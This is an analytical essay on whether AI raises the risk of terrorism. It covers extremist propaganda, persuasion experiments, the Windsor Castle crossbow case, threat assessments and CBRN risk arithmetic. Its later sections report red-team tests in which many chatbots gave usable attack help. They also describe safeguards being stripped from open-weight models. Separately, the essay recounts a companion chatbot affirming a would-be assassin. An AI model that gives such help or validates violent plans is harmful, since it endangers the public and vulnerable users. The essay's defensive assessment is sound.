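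This record contains no CBRN attack with proven help from AI, which is mildly reassuring, but such attacks were always rare. Binder's database lists 284 attacks and attempts over 35 years, or about eight a year. At least 43 per cent of them took place during an insurgency, which leaves between four and five a year outside one. If a quarter of the people behind those now used chatbots as a reference tool, there would be roughly one case a year, and police would not necessarily publish the details. ChatGPT came out only about four years ago, and most of Juelich's evidence comes from 2023 and 2024.

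## Does AI help violent movements recruit?

AI could make attacks more likely by increasing the number of people who want to attack, even if it teaches no attacker a new skill. It makes propaganda easier to produce and translate. A chatbot can try to persuade people one at a time, or agree with a lone actor when friends would contradict them. A group may also need fewer recruits if AI can do the work of specialists.

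There is good evidence that violent movements use AI for propaganda, but hardly any that it has brought them recruits. It could help in several ways. A sect of 30 people whose leader preaches in one language could use AI translation to reach sympathisers in a dozen countries, though some of the people it reached might be police. A persuasive chatbot could talk to hundreds of enquirers at once, while the leader can talk to only a few. A chatbot that agreed with everyone might produce an attacker who shared the sect's beliefs but had never met its members. If a chatbot could replace an engineer, the sect would not need to recruit one who wanted mass death.

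### The Islamic State's newsreaders

The best-documented AI propaganda comes from supporters of the Islamic State. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, date the first AI-generated images in the group's online networks to about 2023. After the group attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters questioned whether Muslims could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. The makers blurred the presenter's face in later bulletins, apparently to respect a religious ban on depicting living beings. The group's official media also seem to have used AI for images and translation.

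In June 2025, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers of its English-language magazine that using AI was a personal duty for every Muslim. It soon retracted the claim, calling it a mistake, and some researchers think other jihadists had ridiculed it. The magazine's suggestions for using AI were mostly banal. One was to ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest fashion.

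Even routine help is useful to a movement short of staff. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024) explains that a shortage of skilled media workers has long held back terrorist propaganda, and that one person with AI can now produce a whole magazine in a day. Quality is no longer much of an obstacle either. In an experiment reported in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, 2024), leading experts gave high credibility scores to AI-written paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines. But good imitations should persuade about as many people as the originals did, and Subrahmanian points out that most such propaganda fails.

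Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI has brought the Islamic State a larger audience, more recruits or more violence. As they note, though, even a handful of new supporters could have lethal consequences. Nobody could detect so small an increase in the available data, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Movements also compete for attention, and their rivals have AI too. An article for the Combating Terrorism Center cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that abundant information makes attention scarce. Suppose a million people see a movement's videos and one in 100,000 joins, giving ten recruits. If translation doubled the audience, 20 people would join. If the volume of other AI-made material then halved the share of viewers who paid attention, the movement would be back to ten.

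### Would believers trust a machine?

Baele and Brace describe two risks for extremists who rely on AI. "Legitimacy hazard" is the risk that followers will discover that a teaching did not come from its supposed author. A cleric may lose the standing that made people obey his rulings if a chatbot turns out to have written them. "Authenticity depletion" is the risk that a movement with too much synthetic material will seem hollow, even to followers who care little about credentials.

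The Combating Terrorism Center's article finds legitimacy hazard and authenticity depletion hard to tell apart. They overlap, but only legitimacy hazard depends on hidden AI use being exposed. A movement that openly admits using AI could still suffer authenticity depletion. For example, a forum full of automated posters might bore its members even if none of them were deceived.

Both risks should be greatest for movements that claim to speak for God. Computer Weekly reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, thinks al-Qaeda may be reluctant to use a bot for propaganda because it values authentic messages from senior leaders. He expects the extreme right to have fewer scruples. Baele and Brace predict that groups such as the Islamic State will use AI for social media and magazines but keep religious rulings for human scholars. Most of the uses Broekaert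 and Clarke observed were images, translation and news bulletins, which fits this prediction fairly well. The quarrel over the newsreader suggests that religious scruples can slow adoption, though in that case blurring the face was enough to get round the objection.

Some propagandists use AI to fake religious authority. Supporters of Muhammad Qasim, an Islamist preacher, spread videos that falsely showed well-known scholars endorsing him as the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. The campaign's three main hashtags drew more than 540 million views on TikTok, but view counts don't measure how many people were converted, and Baele and Brace think the fakery reduced the campaign's legitimacy.

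A small apocalyptic group would probably face a different problem, because a chatbot that answered questions about doctrine would compete with its leader. Members of such groups typically believe that their leader has special access to the truth, as Shoko Asahara's followers did. They could ask the chatbot about doubts they dared not raise in the group. The leader might therefore use AI to address outsiders but forbid members to use it.

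### What the persuasion experiments found

Chatbots can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK, who discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The persuasive conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, moved people about 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

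A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. If the average effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 9.4 points to less than four. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the common fear that AI will find the perfect message for each person.

AI can also persuade people better than professionals can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI competed against 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more than they did. AI was also better at getting people to donate real money. The conversations were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voice and manner as they do on a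 doorstep.

A change in opinion does not necessarily lead to action, however. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signing a petition is free and takes a few seconds, so we can infer little from it about who would join a violent movement.

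Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist belief, and early results on them were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory reduced believers' belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that argument could rarely change such beliefs.

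Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later found that AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically different. Religious people were no easier to persuade than others.

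Three findings suggest that the truth has some advantage. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. When the researchers revealed the deception and had an AI correct the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. One of four newer models, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue in favour, though the other three raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

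None of these experiments measured whether anyone became willing to kill. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) came closer by asking American adults how far they thought political violence was justified, but approving of violence on a questionnaire is far from carrying out an attack. The volunteers were also mostly ordinary people with mild opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political conversations with an AI if nobody paid them.

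Even a small average increase in willingness to use violence could greatly increase the number of people who act. Suppose that willingness follows a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 15, and that only people above 95 act. About three people in ten million would act. If AI moved everyone up by ten points, about seven in a million would, roughly 25 times as many. This assumes that a conversation moves everyone equally, which nobody has shown. People may resist persuasion far more strongly when the subject is killing than when it is housing policy.

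### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. He told the chatbot that he was an assassin, and it kept saying it loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so.

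The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became mentally ill, and he bought the crossbow about three weeks before he joined Replika. Chail, a Sikh, was not motivated mainly by religion. He mainly wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-commanded troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had come to identify with the villains of *Star Wars*.

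The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. A psychiatrist who treated Chail thought that loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed that Chail was psychotic but also thought the supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail believed he was communicating with an angel and would join Sarai after death, which he called quite a big motivating factor. Davis and Jenkins had listed the promise of heaven among the beliefs that sustain a would-be martyr, and Chail found a version of that promise through the chatbot.

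The same chatbot also helped to stop him. It had said that his purpose was to live, and he told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that account and sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital. The case shows how much influence a fairly crude program could have on an isolated person within a month, but one case is not enough to establish whether the chatbot made an attack more or less likely overall.

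### Chatbots and religious delusions

Chail's belief in an angel has later parallels. In 2025, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined 17 reported cases in which chatbots seemed to have fed psychotic thinking. Some users thought they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, and some thought the AI was conscious or divine. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may strengthen a belief that a friend would question.

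Case reports cannot show how often this happens, or whether the users would have become ill anyway. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, and Chail also heard voices in the static of a car radio. Unlike static, a chatbot responds to what the user says, which is a good reason to suspect it can do more harm.

The link to violence is weaker still. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people, and the great majority will have harmed nobody. Someone who believes that God has chosen them may preach, write or wait. Researchers would need to follow many such people, both chatbot users and non-users, to learn whether AI makes violent forms of that belief more common.

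### A recruiter nobody sent

Sceptics argue that radicalisation is a social process. People have usually joined violent movements through friends, relatives and congregations, and according to the Combating Terrorism Center's article, researchers have not yet shown how to automate such a messy process. The article also finds no evidence that terrorist groups have used AI to target propaganda at susceptible individuals.

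This is a strong argument about movements, but it applies less to people who radicalise themselves. Someone alone with a chatbot doesn't need a cleric to approve what it teaches, so legitimacy hazard does not arise. Scarce attention isn't an obstacle either, because the user has chosen to talk and may do so for hours every day. The same article accepts that lone actors could create their own radicalisers, and Subrahmanian thinks a chatbot could act as mentor and confidant. Radicalisation can remain social without another person if a lonely user treats the chatbot as a friend.

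Real cases are harder to interpret. In April 2025 Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy in Vienna and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot but did find ChatGPT conversations full of his violent fantasies. It is unknown whether the chatbot's replies made him more dangerous, or whether he would otherwise have confided in someone who was a worse influence.

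### Needing fewer people

AI might help a small religious group most by reducing the number of people it has to recruit. Subrahmanian thinks one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that it lets people with less training do work once reserved for experts. A sect that no longer needed a chemist would not have to convert one, which is hard because most chemists have careers and no wish to kill.

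Fewer members also means fewer possible informers, who are the central weakness of violent groups in Berman and Laitin's club model. If each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot of ten people has about a 40 per cent chance of betrayal, and a plot of four has about a 19 per cent chance. A smaller group also has fewer people who might object, as some recruits to R.I.S.E. did in 1972.

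So far, the only specialists AI has been shown to replace are translators, designers and newsreaders. Boko Haram assigned extra people to work with chatbots, and the beginners in the largest laboratory trial gained little from mid-2025 models. Subrahmanian adds that AI does not provide the trust, money and experience that advanced operations require.

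## How do threat assessments rate the danger?

Governments expect most terrorism to come from individuals and small groups with guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs. In their published assessments, they describe AI mainly as an aid to propaganda and hacking, and say little about apocalyptic groups. Analysts outside government disagree about whether AI will change this, though they are often judging different dangers.

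### Intent, capability and opportunity

Assessors usually ask whether a group wants to carry out a given kind of attack (intent), whether it has the skills, people and money (capability), and whether circumstances allow it (opportunity). Opportunity might be an unguarded target, materials on open sale or police who are looking elsewhere. The factors multiply, so there is no threat if any one is zero. Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted a nuclear bomb in 2001 but had almost no means of making one. The four-premise argument about AI covers intent and capability but leaves out opportunity, which an AI system can do little to provide.

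Broadly, officials set Britain's national threat level by weighing the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act. They publish the result as a single word. "Severe", the second-highest level, means that an attack is highly likely. But a stabbing that injures one person would count as an attack, so the level can be severe while the chance of a mass-casualty attack is tiny.

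Assessors worry about strong groups even when those groups seem to have other priorities, because intent can change faster than capability. The *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that many armed groups in Africa are growing stronger. They may have no plans to attack the United States today, but a war or a new leader could change that within months.

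For common events, a forecaster can start from the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened before. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year by counting last year's fires. This method fails for an event that has never happened, such as a terrorist biological attack that kills thousands, because a count of zero does not mean the risk is zero.

Statisticians use a rule of thumb when an event has not happened in n years. If its true rate is constant, that rate could be as high as about 3/n a year. At higher rates, the chance of seeing no events in that period would be less than 5 per cent. Thirty years without an attack are therefore just about compatible with a true rate of one attack a decade.

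The rule assumes that the rate of attacks is constant, which is disputed. If AI has raised the rate, only the years since then are evidence of the current rate, and ChatGPT is about four years old. Four years without an attack hardly help to distinguish a rate of one attack a decade from one a century, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time is 67 per cent at the first rate and 96 per cent at the second.

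### Aum and Iraq

Assessors have seriously underestimated some threats and seriously overestimated others. Foreign intelligence agencies overlooked Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement led by a yoga teacher, until it attacked Tokyo, because they were watching states and known terrorist groups.

Seven years later, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Officials in the Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein would pass such weapons to al-Qaeda, and the United States invaded in March 2003. American inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

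The fear had some basis. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors. Someone had just posted anthrax to American senators, and bin Ladin had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. But none of this showed that Iraq still had the weapons or meant to share them. Analysts instead used claims from unreliable defectors and took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

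Overestimating a threat can also be dangerous. According to figures that Peter Bergen cites, the invasion of Iraq and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The invasion was supposed to prevent an alliance between Saddam's regime and al-Qaeda, but it helped bring some of his former officials together with al-Qaeda's new Iraqi branch, which went on to use crude chemical weapons.

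The same faulty reasoning could distort judgements about AI. A high score on a virology test, a fatwa approving weapons of mass destruction and an arrest for plotting with a plant poison may all be real, but together they do not show that any one group has the weapon, the will and the chance to use it. Such a group can still exist for years without anyone noticing, as Aum did.

### What governments say

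The newest American warning is a federal bulletin from September 2026. ABC30's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) quotes it as saying that foreign terrorist organisations "continue to encourage attacks in the United States". This is evidence of intent but not of any new capability.

The Department of Homeland Security normally publishes a Homeland Threat Assessment each year. It had not released the 2026 edition by the end of July, according to *Failure to Protect* (HSGAC, 2026), a report from the Senate's homeland security committee that sharply criticizes the Trump administration. A draft leaked in January to the journalist Ken Klippenstein, who reports in *Leaked Doc* that officials expected domestic violent extremists to remain the most active attackers and plotters. Officials put the threat from people in the United States inspired by foreign terrorist groups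 at its highest in five years, but thought that groups such as the Islamic State had "a diminished capability". They also expressed considerable concern about mass-casualty attacks and targeted violence.

Earlier editions dealt more directly with CBRN weapons and AI. In one, officials judged that domestic extremists and criminals would be the most likely to carry out a CBRN attack, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The department counts people inspired by foreign jihadist groups separately, so this judgement ranked jihadists below both. It fits Binder's finding that every individual known to have killed five or more people with CBRN materials had a criminal motive. But the people most likely to use a poison may not be the most likely to kill thousands with it. In the 2025 edition, officials expected generative AI to "incrementally enhance" hackers' tools, according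 to the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

In their annual assessment, published in March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged al-Qaeda and the Islamic State much weaker than at their peaks and thought the most likely attacker in the United States was a lone actor already living there. They called the spread of Islamist ideology a fundamental threat to Western civilisation. HSGAC objects that Western civilisation has survived 25 years of Islamist attacks, and that the agencies lump together Sunni and Shia groups with different aims. The agencies' discussion of weapons of mass destruction is about governments, not terrorists.

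The department's categories fit apocalyptic groups poorly because the department sorts attackers largely by political grievance and by whether a foreign organisation inspired them. An American version of Aum would probably count as domestic extremism, but perhaps only after it turned violent.

Threat assessments have also had trouble classifying people who reject society altogether. The administration's May 2026 counterterrorism strategy leaves out nihilistic violent extremists, although the FBI's director had told Congress that they accounted for a "large chunk" of 1,700 open domestic terrorism investigations. HSGAC cites a review of 74 plots and attacks in the United States in 2025, which attributed 16 to nihilism and fewer than half as many to militant Islamism. The reviewers could not identify an ideology in another 32, so the true ranking could differ. Even so, an assessment that covers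 only religious groups would miss many people with no stake in the world's survival.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with the backing of about 30 countries, focuses on what AI systems can do and gives little attention to attackers' beliefs. It notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

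European officials have concentrated on radicalisation and propaganda. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warned in a July 2025 report about chatbots that might encourage lone attackers, and discussed Jaswant Singh Chail's case. In its 2025 *Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (TE-SAT), Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 58 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2024, attributed 24 of them to jihadists, and discussed generative AI mainly as a source of propaganda. The United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, examined terrorists' use of AI as early as 2021, but they described possibilities more than established practice.

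These official views are compatible because police and intelligence officials describe the attacks they expect soon, most of which need little skill, while scientists who assess AI describe what its users might become able to do. Neither the officials nor the scientists have published a good estimate of how likely an apocalyptic group is to use AI successfully.

### Hype, efficiency or a new danger?

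The most sceptical recent account from outside government is by the security scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin. They argued in May 2026 that a technology matters to terrorists only if they can get it, use it reliably and achieve something with it. By that test, AI makes propaganda and research more efficient, but there is little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. They also argued that terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but slow to adopt unfamiliar weapons.

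Glazzard and his colleagues also warn that imagined catastrophes have misled governments before. In 2009 President Barack Obama said that al-Qaeda wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States, but they find that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They fear an "availability cascade", in which people find a danger more plausible the more they hear about it, and then spend money on it that would have done more good elsewhere. Their article appeared two months before Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram. Her interviews weaken any claim that terrorists hardly use AI, but mostly describe the efficiency gains that the sceptics expected.

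Daniel Byman and Subrahmanian also expect change to be gradual. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group can lose members or hiding places when an experiment fails. They expect less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent. But they make an exception for cults, nihilists and others who want mass death or the end of the world instead of political change. Such people have no supporters to lose, and Byman and Subrahmanian consider them a bigger biological danger than ordinary terrorist groups.

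Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks the attention given to biological weapons has obscured a nearer danger. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects small groups to use cheap drones and open-weight models for targeted attacks from a distance, probably within a few years. A mediocre model may be good enough for terrorists, who often care less than armies do about hitting the wrong person.

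Fishman points out that movements have cultivated self-sacrifice partly because they lacked accurate long-range weapons, and a person can carry a bomb to its target. If a machine could deliver the bomb instead, people who fear death could carry out attacks that used to require someone willing to die. Some of them might be easier to deter, since they would survive and could go to prison, but the police would first have to find them.

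In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which two attackers killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris three weeks earlier, which killed 130. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. But the Paris attacks also involved seven more attackers, several of whom had fought in Syria. A chatbot might have improved the San Bernardino couple's plan, but it would not have provided more gunmen.

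Bergen accepts most of the sceptics' account of the history, but in September 2026 he argued that the danger may now be real. Militants are often well educated, AI can answer technical questions that once required a specialist, and in August scientists at Stanford announced that AI had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. He quotes Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable."

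Bergen acknowledges that the Stanford work shows what scientists can do in a good laboratory, which is far from what a terrorist could do in a hidden one. He also finds the current warnings more credible than those of 2002 because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. But Fishman points out that AI companies regard the government as a customer and a regulator, so they benefit from stressing how important their technology is. He discloses that he has an interest too, since his company sells safety services to AI developers. These interests do not make anyone wrong, but test results that outsiders can check are better evidence than the reputation of whoever gives the warning.

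Much of the disagreement is over which danger deserves attention. Fishman and Brobst are concerned with likely attacks that would kill tens or hundreds of people, while Bergen is concerned with an unlikely one that might kill more than the September 11 attacks did. Broekaert and Clarke consider these concerns compatible, concluding that AI makes the worst cases worse but only moderately increases the severity of the likelier ones.

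Glazzard and his colleagues disagree with Bergen mainly about evidence. They want evidence that terrorists have used AI to do something new before they call it a transformation. That standard is sensible for bombings and stabbings, which are common enough to study, but it works badly for an attack whose first success would be a disaster. Bergen relies more on what the technology can do, which gives earlier warning but risks repeating the mistake over Iraq.

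Slow early progress also doesn't show that the danger is low. Broekaert and Clarke say violent groups typically adopt a technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough and then a contest with the authorities. A group in the first phase looks much the same whether or not a breakthrough is coming.

### Forecasts of a large outbreak

As part of its work on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage.

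The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so none of these figures estimates the risk of terrorism alone.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning how little AI had helped the trial's beginners. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. The answers were also closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have changed their estimates to be closer to everyone else's.

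The researchers then described a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. Under this assumption, respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. When they assumed that half of the beginners succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

These medians lie close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success among beginners adds a little over 0.02 percentage points to the risk. If we extend the line back to a trial in which no beginner succeeds, a risk of about 0.2 per cent remains. On this reading, roughly two-thirds of the original 0.3 per cent comes from accidents, governments and trained people, and the rest depends on beginners. Medians need not match any one person's reasoning, but this would explain why a fivefold uplift did not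 raise the risk fivefold.

Respondents did not expect such a large uplift soon. They predicted that about 7 per cent of an AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Both the virologists and the superforecasters had overestimated the original AI group, expecting 40 per cent and 16 per cent to succeed when about 5 per cent did. But the institute notes that AI has generally improved faster on written tests than forecasters expected.

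The forecasts also help in judging whether Brobst or Bergen has the right priorities. If the yearly risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, that adds an average of 400 deaths a year. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, as Breaking Defense points out, so on that figure Brobst's priorities look right. If the outbreak killed ten million people, the average would be 40,000 extra deaths a year, and Bergen's priorities would look right. The answer depends on how many people the worst attacks could kill, which is even harder to forecast than how often they would happen.

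### One success a century or one a decade?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could change the risk and how little anyone knows about its size. Suppose that 200 individuals and groups in the world are committed to a mass-casualty CBRN attack. If 5 per cent of them try each year, there are ten attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is

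200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the rate rises to one a decade. The chance of at least one success in the next ten years goes from about 10 per cent to about 63 per cent.

| Assumptions | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1% | 100 years |
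| Ability doubles | 10 | 0.2% | 50 years |
| Ability rises tenfold | 10 | 1% | 10 years |
| Tenfold ability, but police stop half the attempts | 5 | 1% | 20 years |
| Tenfold ability, and twice as many try | 20 | 1% | 5 years |
| Starting ability, but only 20 committed actors | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Nobody knows how many committed actors there are. American intelligence agencies estimate that al-Qaeda has between 15,000 and 28,000 members and the Islamic State between 12,000 and 18,000, but most are fighting local wars and may have no interest in a mass-casualty attack. Lone actors and small sects are even harder to count because the authorities may not know they exist.

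The share who try each year is also a guess. Binder's database contains about 17 CBRN events a year, but that count includes abandoned plots and minor poisonings and omits attempts that nobody discovered.

The chance of success is the hardest input to estimate from history. Suppose that 20 serious attempts had all failed. That outcome would have a 98 per cent probability if each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and an 82 per cent probability if each had a 1 per cent chance. The danger would be ten times greater in the second case, but the record would barely help to distinguish it from the first.

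Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three starting numbers could be three times too high or three times too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one success in 2,700 years to one in less than four years.

No one has measured a tenfold gain in ability either. But AI could produce one through small gains at each step of a plan, because those gains compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five steps from 25 to 40 per cent, the whole plan's chance would rise from about 0.1 to about 1 per cent. Subrahmanian's "cumulative" change could therefore have a large effect on a long project, even if it made little difference to a stabbing. The gain would be much smaller if AI helped with only two steps and the attacker had to find materials and avoid the police alone.

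The inputs may also affect one another. Greater ability could lead to more attempts, as attackers switch away from guns. More attempts by unskilled attackers might also lead to more arrests and make the authorities more alert to other attackers.

The calculation is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting when an attack will happen. If nothing else changes, a tenfold gain in ability makes success ten times as frequent, whether there are 20 committed actors or 2,000. But ten times a very small risk may still be small, and nobody knows the starting risk, which is needed to decide how much to spend on prevention.

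## What reduces the risk when threats do not work?

An attacker who does not fear punishment still has to learn what to do, obtain supplies, avoid the police and then hurt many people. Governments and companies can intervene at each step. If better AI made attempts ten times as likely to succeed, four measures that each halved the attacker's chances would together divide them by 16, more than cancelling the increase. This assumes the measures fail independently, which they often will not. For example, a biologist's university post may help them pass both an AI company's checks and a DNA supplier's.

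### What chatbots refuse

AI companies protect the first barrier, knowledge, with trained refusals, filters and account bans. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, points out that a model's safeguards determine how much help it gives, up to the limit of its ability. A weak model that answers everything may therefore be less dangerous than a strong one whose safeguards occasionally fail.

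Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) gives fuller results for the test in which about a third of 27 models' answers were usable. The testers counted help as usable if it went beyond what is easy to find with a web search. Of the responses to almost 2,500 requests, 57 per cent were full refusals, and another 15 per cent opened with a refusal but then supplied the content.

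Two of the 27 models had already lost their safeguards and complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, but they raise the average only slightly. The other 25 models helped about 28 per cent of the time, assuming that every model received the same number of requests and that all of the two models' compliance counted as usable help. The benchmark used only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation has identified, so the organisation regards the results as a minimum.

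That is true of the answers, but the beginners in Hong's laboratory trial gained little from mid-2025 models, even without the companies' filters. Advice about a simpler weapon might be easier to follow, but a benchmark of answers cannot test that.

Safeguards were also uneven. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons, probably because developers had concentrated on the most recognisable threats. Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest. Some developers had prevented failures that others had not, which suggests that many of the failures come from a lack of effort. But someone looking for help can try several chatbots, as Boko Haram's factions did, so weak safeguards at one company can make those at the others less effective.

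The organisation's October results look worse, with three in five of more than 130 models failing. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. This standard is so strict that a model with a 99.5 per cent chance of refusing each of 300 requests on such subjects would still have a 78 per cent chance of answering at least one and failing. The standard makes sense if one good answer is enough to cause a disaster, but the failure rate is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would get help. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that terrorists were using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

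The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN in November and December 2025 to test how ten popular chatbots respond to users planning violence. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75 per cent of the time and discouraged violence in 12 per cent of cases. Claude discouraged it in 76 per cent. OpenAI and Google said they had introduced new models since the tests.

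The objection is reasonable, because a result from 2025 does not describe a chatbot in late 2026. But the objection does not show that the new models are safer, and the 2026 tests suggest that the problem remains. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that covert testers obtained viable attack plans from leading chatbots.

Even imperfect refusals by AI models should discourage impulsive people and waste the time of patient ones. They may also leave a beginner unsure whether an answer is complete. Nobody has measured how many attackers give up after a refusal, because those who do rarely come to anyone's attention.

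Vetted access is a stricter form of the same protection. The developer checks who a customer is and why they need a powerful model. Anthropic already offers Mythos only to approved organisations. Vetting lets vaccine researchers get answers that a company would not want to give everyone, and it shuts out most lone actors. It is weaker against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of credentials, and so might the doctors accused over the Delhi explosion. Strict vetting also favours well-known institutions over small laboratories in poor countries, which may have equally good reasons to ask.

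### Models that nobody can recall

All these protections depend on a company controlling access to the model. A user can run an open-weight model on a private computer, where the developer cannot filter the answers, see the conversation or ban the user.

Training a model to refuse does not solve this, because other people can undo the training. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, one of Meta's Llama models scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The organisation also counted more than 29,000 entries advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Some entries may be duplicates or offer models too weak to be useful, and most people who download these models have no interest in terrorism.

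There are still good reasons to release open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. A university can study how it works, and a start-up can adapt it without paying for each query. Open models also make collaboration easier, according to Semafor. They prevent a few companies from deciding who may use an important technology and for what, which matters to people whose governments want to control it.

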